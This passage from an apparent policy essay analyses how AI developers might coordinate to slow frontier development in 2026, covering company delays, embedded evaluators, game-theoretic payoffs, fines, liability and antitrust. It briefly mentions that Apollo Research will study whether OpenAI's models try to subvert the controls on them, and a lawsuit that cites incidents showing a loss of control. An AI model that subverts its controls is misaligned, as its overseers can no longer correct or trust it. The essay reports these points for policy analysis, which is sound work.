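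OpenAI's leaders had made similar arguments a few days earlier. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop systems it couldn't safeguard well enough, and attached no condition about rivals. In a later post, OpenAI argued that global standards would help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

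Even advocates of slowing down support it only within limits. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

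Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms of the White House meeting as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

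A leading developer's call for everyone to slow down may be self-serving, because a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Support from a company further behind is better evidence that both would gain, but a three-word endorsement is easy to give.

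### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, some of these companies joined governments in a declaration called the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders evaluate those systems and set up ways to shut the systems down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

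ABC Color reports that the leaders of eight countries besides France, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, took part. Seven companies also took part, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency said the companies had signed but gave no timetable or penalties. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting.

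A missing signatory matters to any developer whose restraint depends on restraint by all its competitors. Google didn't sign the Paris Call, so Anthropic couldn't infer from it that Google would be careful. Google did sign the White House accord, but neither document limits the pace of development, so companies can keep every promise in both and still race.

### What the companies have done

| Date | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
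|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax its requirements after a rival's lapse | Changes in the risks that other developers create |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to hold back whatever rivals do | A collective action problem |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Security and monitoring had to improve |
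| October 2026 | Anthropic | Met a goal for testing its safeguards almost three months early | It may have to stop misuse by more sophisticated attackers |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Confirmed that it had held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety and security |

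Competitors are among the reasons for only the first two, and both loosened a commitment. OpenAI did so in 2025 by giving itself an option. Anthropic dropped a promise in 2026 before any rival had forced it to, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The 2019 definition covers this kind of decision because Anthropic acted on what it expected others to do.

OpenAI's delays are evidence that a developer can hold back without waiting for the others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI acted after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest run was still on hold when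 it announced the two-week pause, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that the new requirements slow the company's releases.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work, though the delay didn't follow an incident of its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Mathur adds that only a few months often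 separate the leading American companies. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of the lead.

But part of this work also benefits the company that does it. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems and built restricted computing clusters, which protect its models and trade secrets from thieves, including competitors. A company might do this whatever it expected its rivals to do. Giving up a lead for a safeguard that mainly protects outsiders would be a harder test of restraint.

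The same companies have also kept investing in faster AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its research while Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down. Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic include its $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions, such as strictly filtering biological information, delaying the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

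A developer that wants everyone to slow down but expects its rivals to continue would behave in much this way, and so would one that only wants to win and finds it useful to sound cautious. To tell them apart, we would need to see what a developer does once it has good evidence that its main rivals are holding back.

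## Inspection, law and antitrust as grounds for expecting restraint

In an assurance game, developers may need only reliable information about their rivals. If abstaining is dominant, the payoffs must change as well. The table sorts the main measures that companies and governments have introduced or proposed.

| Measure | What rivals learn | What happens to the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors in each company | Whether a company's precautions hold up | Little, unless a bad report drives customers away |
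| Shared measurements of progress | Whether a company has stayed within a limit | Nothing directly |
| Legal duties backed by fines | What each company has promised and some of its failures | *c* and *d* fall |
| Liability for harm | Little before an accident | *c* and *d* fall for careless companies |
| Antitrust waiver or guidance | What companies may now tell one another | *a* rises if cooperating carried a legal risk |

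### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave inside access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

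OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

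| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
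| Right to comment on redactions | Yes, without revealing what they cover | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI has to be told before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |

Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar OpenAI from redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

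Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers say the arrangements fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and sets different terms for each group. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the point about terms is still valid, because a clean report after six weeks with one set of tests is weaker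 evidence than one after months of nearly full access.

Anthropic's terms vary too. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. This investment would build expertise, but it would also give Accenture a large stake in staying on good terms with the company it evaluates.

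### Whether rivals learn enough

An assessor doesn't have to be very good to help companies that almost trust each other. In the assurance game with a trust threshold of two thirds, suppose a company thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be careful, and an assessor gives the rival a clean report. The assessor would clear 90 percent of careful companies. The company's estimate rises above two thirds if the assessor would clear fewer than about 67 percent of careless ones. If the company's estimate starts at 30 percent, the assessor would have to clear fewer than about 19 percent of careless companies.

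But the rival has to believe the report without seeing most of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators get deep access because some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In its first large report after that announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

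Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing a roadmap would have increased the risks METR worries about. He added, in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that this review began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators. His argument is a good one, but a rival that read the report learned that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, and learned much less about whether Anthropic would slow down if others did. This could easily lead the rival to speed up its own development.

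Companies' fear of leaks may also prevent the most useful comparison, which is between rival companies' precautions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but nobody would see two companies' precautions side by side. A company deciding whether to hold back needs to know how its rivals' precautions compare with its own.

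The assessments at OpenAI mostly cover whether its models are safe and its monitoring works. They are useful for estimating risk. But *p* is the probability that a company will keep up its safety work in future, perhaps after a rival has taken the lead, and past good conduct is only partial evidence of that.

### What companies could measure

A limit on progress is easier to trust if outsiders can tell when a company crosses it. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

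Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's own record. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns of drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore keep its loss steady while making its models more capable. Loss also varies with the test text, so companies would have to agree on the text too.

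Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The oversight measure is closest to what Askell and colleagues mean by cooperating. The other two mainly show how fast a company is moving, and according to the race models, such information can either calm rivals or reveal that the race is close.

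A limit on the computing power that companies use to improve their models would have to define which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to escape the limit. Counting everything an AI company does would be safest, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore exclude some safety and product work, and accept that the definition will sometimes count harmless work. This is a sensible choice if abstaining from cooperation is the dominant strategy, since every company then gains by relabelling. Companies in an assurance game have less reason to cheat and could manage with a looser definition.

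### Fines and liability

Measurement does not reduce what a company gains by being the only one to cut safety. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, a fine of more than 2 would remove this gain if a careless company always had to pay it. If regulators catch only one careless company in four, the fine has to exceed 8. Assessors can therefore help even where trust does not, by making it more likely that a careless company will pay the fine.

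The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. If skipping some tests would win it a lead worth $5 billion, even a certain fine wouldn't deter it. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and the company could then lose much of what it gained by being first.

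California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading developer. The law probably helps mainly by increasing trust between developers, because each can now expect its rivals to follow their frameworks or change them publicly.

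But companies write these frameworks themselves. In criticisms of Anthropic that Zvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin complains that alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy the company created a weaker compliance framework that has no binding provisions on using models internally. The promise the state can enforce may then be weaker than the one rivals have read about.

The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so EU rules are likely to cover more of these models.

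California is testing a heavier kind of pressure in court. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the state wins substantial damages, other developers will have a better idea of how much carelessness could cost them. Federal law could weaken such pressure. A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted would have replaced significant parts of state law, though Amodei has since said he opposes broad preemption, as Zvi notes. Federal vetting of models before release is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework for it.

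Liability can deter carelessness more than a fine because it grows with the harm. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the prize is 10 and there is a 10 percent risk of a disaster that costs each company 20 (*a* = 5, *b* = −2, *c* = 7, *d* = 2.5). If a court makes any careless company pay a further amount *L* after a disaster, *c* and *d* each fall by 0.1*L* on average.

| Liability of a careless company (L) | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival is careless | Game |
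|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Cut safety | Cut safety | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 to 45 | Be careful | Cut safety | Assurance game |
| Above 45 | Be careful | Be careful | Being careful is dominant |

Information can help a company in the top row only after its liability increases, while a company in the middle row may need only an assessor's report on its rival. A company in the last row needs neither trust nor coordination, but reaching that row depends on whether courts can tell which companies were careless and whether those companies can pay damages.

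### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade each plant, and the chief executives of the other companies hear the results. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the sociologist Joseph Rees, describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

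Peach Bottom suggests that inspection and peer pressure weren't enough to correct the worst performer until the regulator acted. INPO also had strong financial incentives to rely on. Insurers consider its grades when setting premiums, and under the Price-Anderson Act every reactor operator must contribute if the damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceed the first layer of insurance. An operator can therefore lose money through another's carelessness, which gives it a good reason to object.

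Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after INPO's founding. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The chemical industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on safety and pollution, but for years no outsider checked their compliance and the association didn't expel those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data on individual plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16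 percent.

The second estimate is surprising, and companies that join such a programme may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Still, neither study found the improvement the programme promised. A plausible reason is that a careless member could share the programme's good name without doing the work, which raises *c*. The association began requiring independent certification in 2005, so these results are about the programme without it.

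AI developers have copied INPO's inspections more than its penalties. They also face a harder task than the nuclear operators did, because an AI company's most informative evidence may be very valuable to its competitors. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were utilities with their own service areas, so they could tell every other plant about a faulty valve without losing customers.

### Why an agreement to hold back may be illegal

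In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements among competitors to limit what they sell as among the most serious. A good cause is usually no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful.

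On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the subscribers allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need to show that an agreement existed, because companies that each slow down for their own reasons don't break the law, even if each expects the others to do the same.

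The most useful promise in an assurance game, "We will wait if you will," is therefore the riskiest one legally. It raises *p* more than a vague statement of support does, but it is much closer to an agreement. Pachocki's suggestion that companies individually adopt common limits falls somewhere between the two. Each company could decide alone, but a court might ask why they all chose the same limits after one of them had published a proposal.

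The legal risk created by a rule meant to preserve competition can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies are in the assurance game with *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, and can cooperate only by making an agreement that exposes each to an expected legal cost of 1.5. Then *a* falls to 2.5, which is less than *c*, so each company does better by abstaining even if the other cooperates.

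Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both are partly right. A company can let in assessors, publish its loss curve or delay its own model without permission, as both of their companies have done. But companies may need a waiver to agree on a joint limit on training or releases, and a company that fears being the only careful one might not act without such a limit.

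Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses and the respondents may not be typical of the field, but guidance without an exemption has some merit. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. That would help companies exchange incident reports or share the cost of safety research, but a plan to delay products would still face close scrutiny.

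Competition authorities have good reasons to scrutinize such agreements. Companies that agree to release fewer or weaker models can charge more for the ones they have, and a common pace protects the leader from being overtaken. An agreement can also hold back safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though all three had the technology to do so. Competition law was protecting the public from cooperation among the companies, much as it protects customers when sellers agree to end a price war.

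A law that requires every developer to slow down avoids most of this difficulty, because the government makes the decision and can take customers and newcomers into account. American companies may lawfully ask for such a law together, even if it would reduce competition. The law would also change the developers' payoffs, which a waiver can do only by removing the legal risk.

### How many developers are enough

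Schelling's *k* is the smallest number of developers that gain by holding back together even if everyone else carries on. Suppose again that each careless developer has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, in which every developer would now lose 100. If three of five developers hold back, the risk falls from 41 to 19 percent, so each developer gains 22 on average, before subtracting what the three lose by holding back.

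One developer can lower the risk by at most 10 points. If it loses 15 points by holding back, it does better not to, whatever the others do, so no developer will start alone. If three hold back together, each comes out 7 points ahead. The table shows what happens with more developers.

| Developers in total | Risk if nobody holds back | Average gain to each if three hold back | k if holding back costs 15 | k if it costs 20 |
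|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 57% | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 65% | 13 | 4 | 5 |

Outsiders raise *k* in two ways. They may cause the disaster even if the members hold back, which makes restraint less valuable, and they may take the members' customers, which raises its cost. With ten developers instead of five and a cost of 20 instead of 15, a workable coalition needs five members instead of three.

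The calculation treats all developers alike, but they differ. A developer far behind may be unable to build a system dangerous enough to cause the disaster, in which case it can stay outside without affecting *k* much. A single careless company at the front can matter more than several further back. The six signatories of the White House accord include most of the leading American developers, so they would be a promising group for a limit on the pace of development, but the accord doesn't include one.

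The length of the delay also matters. If the members are six months ahead of outsiders, they can all wait three months and still be in front. A delay of a year would let outsiders overtake them, so they would lose much more by holding back. A few American companies may therefore be enough for a short pause, while a long one would also need the leading Chinese developers. Amodei's plan follows the same order, leaving authoritarian governments for last.

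Governments can reduce the number of outsiders without getting every country to agree. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based, so a Chinese or American developer has to follow them or give up its EU customers. This works less well on a developer that earns little in the EU, or on a state that wants advanced AI for its own military. In those cases, the members would need an agreement with the other government and a way to check that it complied.
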